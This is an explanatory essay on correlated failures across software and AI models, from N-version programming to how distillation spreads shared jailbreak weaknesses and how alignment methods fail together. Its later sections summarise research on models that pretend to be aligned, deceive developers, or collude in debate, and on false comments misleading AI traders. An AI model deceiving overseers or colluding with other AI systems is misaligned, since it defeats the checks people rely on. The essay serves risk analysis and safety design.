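Owners who are free to switch software may still not do so. Suppose two owners run the same program, the risk of sharing its flaws costs each of them 2, and switching costs 1. If one owner switches, both escape the shared risk but only that owner pays, so each would prefer the other to switch. If they can't coordinate, game theory predicts that each will stay with 75% probability, and they will end up running the same program about 63% of the time. Neti and colleagues concluded that people need some coordination as well as a choice of software, which supports Geer's doubt that the market would correct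 itself.

Different products may also share flaws. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* found that analysts who assume that different products' vulnerabilities are unrelated overestimate how hard an attacker has to work.

### Independently written programs

An N-version system sends each input to all its versions and accepts the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000. At least two will then fail together on about three inputs in 100 million, so the vote is more than 3,000 times as reliable as any one version. But if the failure of one version gives each of the others a 10% chance of failing, two or more may fail together on as many as three inputs in 100,000. The vote may then be only about three times as reliable as a single version.

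Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). They ran 27 versions, written by programmers working separately at two universities, on a million inputs and rejected the assumption. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described the versions as extremely reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990).

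One likely reason for the shared failures is that some inputs are hard for almost any programmer, just as some questions are hard for every copy of an AI model. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the teams' working environments would do little to prevent such failures. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

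A second version may still be worth having for a threefold improvement, but a designer can't assume the 3,000-fold improvement and may be unable to test for it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently when they are as reliable as life-critical software must be. If the versions in the example failed independently, two given versions would fail together once in 100 million inputs. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, a million tests would probably show no joint failure.

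Writing several versions of a program is expensive, so N-version programming was long confined mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again trying many versions of one specification because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably share its habits and any mistakes in the specification. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes.

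### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, as summarized by Ross, So and colleagues (2026) in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the 60% figure does not show how often both models are wrong.

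Ross and colleagues attributed the agreement in that study largely to shared architectures. In their own experiment, they tested whether capability or provider better predicts which models behave alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Buying when the price is below the true value is sensible, so they removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained. The remainder reflected other habits, some of which might be reasonable. They measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

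Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Capability and provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on which general capability test Ross and colleagues used. Capability was a strong predictor with either test, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

The finding about providers is the weaker of the two. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven could include at most three pairs from the same company. That is too few to show that the provider doesn't matter. The models were also well behind the best of late 2026, although the trend suggests that stronger models would be more alike.

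Averaging many models removed only about half of a single model's variance. By the formula for effective numbers, any number of such models would count as about two independent ones, much like the nine AI judges that counted as two.

In another experiment, Ross and colleagues let copies of one model trade in a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, a larger share of them kept the price closer to the true value. Ross and colleagues then showed every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the information overstated the true value by 25% to 30%. In markets with only AI traders, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as it was with random traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

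Each of these markets contained only one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would do better. A mixture would probably have failed too, because the false comments misled all three models that Ross and colleagues tried. An investment firm that wants independent assessments from different models may therefore need to give them different sources of information.

### How separate models acquire the same flaws

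Developers often train a model partly on text that another model has written. This practice, called distillation, can carry flaws from one company's model to another's. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus.

They measured the effect by asking how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. If one attack is enough, the group is a monoculture in practice, whoever made the models. They tested two groups before and after distillation:

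| Average number of attacks needed | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from one family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five companies | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

After both rounds of training, the group of six offered less variety than two models with entirely separate weaknesses. The individual models became easier to attack, but this explains only part of the decline. In a third group of ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3%, while the measure for the group fell by 15%. The tests assumed attackers had full access to the models' weights, so the results apply most directly to models that anyone can download.

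Models can also share flaws because they learned from the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, was an early test of this. They measured how often every model in a set failed the same person and divided that rate by the rate expected if the failures were independent. They trained some sets of models on identical loan or census records and others on separate samples from the same source. The models trained on identical records generally failed the same people more often. Average accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so a buyer who compared accuracy figures would have missed the difference.

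Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests with photographs of faces, models that Bommasani and colleagues trained from scratch shared more failures than models adapted from one base model. The researchers suspected that the base model's much broader training data had kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the small photograph collection. A shared component can reduce shared errors if it is better than what each developer would have built alone.

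Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. If a model errs because of random choices during training, another run may get the answer right, but every run is likely to fail if the data lack the necessary examples.

If one loan applicant in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group that lenders should accept, a random sample of 10,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Every model trained on a sample that misses the group may reject all of the group's members. Training more models on the same sample would not help them, but using a sample of 100,000 would, because the chance of missing the group falls to about 1 in 22,000.

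### When every firm uses the same algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make it fail for all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is better than what each decision-maker would use alone.

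An example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, whose true worth is 2, 1 and 0. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants itself or buy a ranking from a vendor, who gives both firms the same one. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor's ranking does so 59.8% of the time. If a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of applicants in the wrong order, which is one of the models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average worth of the person a firm hires is:

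| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm buys the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm buys the ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better by buying the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would have had if neither had bought. The second firm to choose loses out because its ranking repeats the first firm's mistakes. An independent ranking would sometimes identify a good applicant whom the vendor had underrated.

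The loss in this example is less than half of one percent. Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It cites a theoretical result that, when firms can choose freely between shared and private rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

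Hedden and Raghavan warn against judging algorithms by a quick analogy with farming. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will find no work anywhere. But if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use, though using different algorithms may change which ten.

This is a good reply about jobs, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of patients who receive a wrong dose or computers that crash is not fixed, so the comparison with a crop disease still holds for these failures, because a shared flaw can harm everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could exclude more people where the number is not fixed, as when every film award goes to the same actor, and they leave medicine to future research.

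They also doubt that separate algorithms would make independent mistakes, since the algorithms learn from overlapping data, and they point out that one algorithm can combine the judgements of many. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. An AI provider could also combine the answers of several models in one service. Customers would get more accurate answers, but a fault in the software that combined them would still affect every customer.

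Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it can hinder learning. Suppose people choose between two products by looking at past results. If the better product does badly at first by chance, everyone who sees the same record may abandon it, and nobody will discover the mistake. If separate groups have separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will keep using the better product. Similarly, if everyone used the same AI model, they would have little evidence about which of its errors another model would avoid.

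### Alignment methods that fail together

AI developers rely on another kind of diversity when they combine several methods of making one model safe, hoping that some will work where others fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate why correlated failures weaken it. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they always fail together.

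Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Another is that judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Three methods had nearly the same weaknesses: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two are also vulnerable to AI systems colluding with each other.

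Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. In representation engineering, developers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and alter it directly. This doesn't require a second AI, but a model that has already learned to deceive might fool the developers. Both could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations, which Dung and Mai thought could defeat all but one of the seven methods.

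Dung and Mai base these judgements on theory and earlier research, and call them exploratory. Listing the conditions that might defeat a method doesn't show how likely any of them is. Still, the comparison gives developers a reason to value unusual methods, even mediocre ones. If a developer's main method misses 10% of dangerous models, adding a second that misses exactly the same ones doesn't help, but adding one that misses 40% independently of the first would reduce the share that escapes both to 4%.

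### When a second model is worth its cost

A company that adopts a second AI model has to pay to test it. Suppose the company can afford 3,000 tests and each model has a flaw that appears once in 1,000 uses. If it tests one model, it has a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. If it splits the tests evenly between two models, it has a 78% chance of seeing each flaw and a 60% chance of seeing both. This supports Schneier's point from 2010 that one system managed by experts may be safer than two that nobody has time to secure.

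The alternative model may also be weaker. If the best model makes a mistake in 1% of tasks and the alternative in 2%, sending half the work to the alternative raises the average to 1.5%. The company accepts 50% more mistakes every day to protect itself against a day when the best model fails badly. Few companies will choose this on their own. Ross and colleagues observe that each has an incentive to use the most capable model, even if everyone would be better off with more variety.

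A company can avoid most of these extra mistakes by keeping the weaker model as a fallback. The model makes no errors while it is idle, and it only has to be good enough for a few days. The company must still check that the fallback works with the product's tools and prompts, ideally by switching to it now and then.

A second model can also check the first one's answers. Suppose the same two models answer 10,000 questions, and the main model gets 100 wrong while the second gets 200 wrong. Both are wrong on 50 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those, in line with the 60% figure. If staff review every disagreement, they will catch 70 of the main model's errors and miss 30. They will also have to review 150 answers that the main model got right. That extra work is reasonable for drug doses, but probably not for film recommendations. A second copy of the main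 model would catch far fewer errors if it were as consistent as GPT-6.2 Astra, which usually repeated its mistakes.

Rewording the question may be a cheaper check. Since the best models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed only one version of a puzzle, software could ask a model the same question in several ways and alert someone if the answers differed. This would be a kind of artificial diversity in the input. It would not catch errors the model makes however the question is worded.

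A single well-tested model is often safer than several when one failure is enough to do lasting harm, because an attacker can target the weakest of the several. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* also found that reducing vulnerabilities and tightly restricting what programs may do were among the most effective defences. A small clinic would probably do best with one model, few permissions and a paper procedure for when the model fails, but a national health service has more reason to want its clinics to choose different models.
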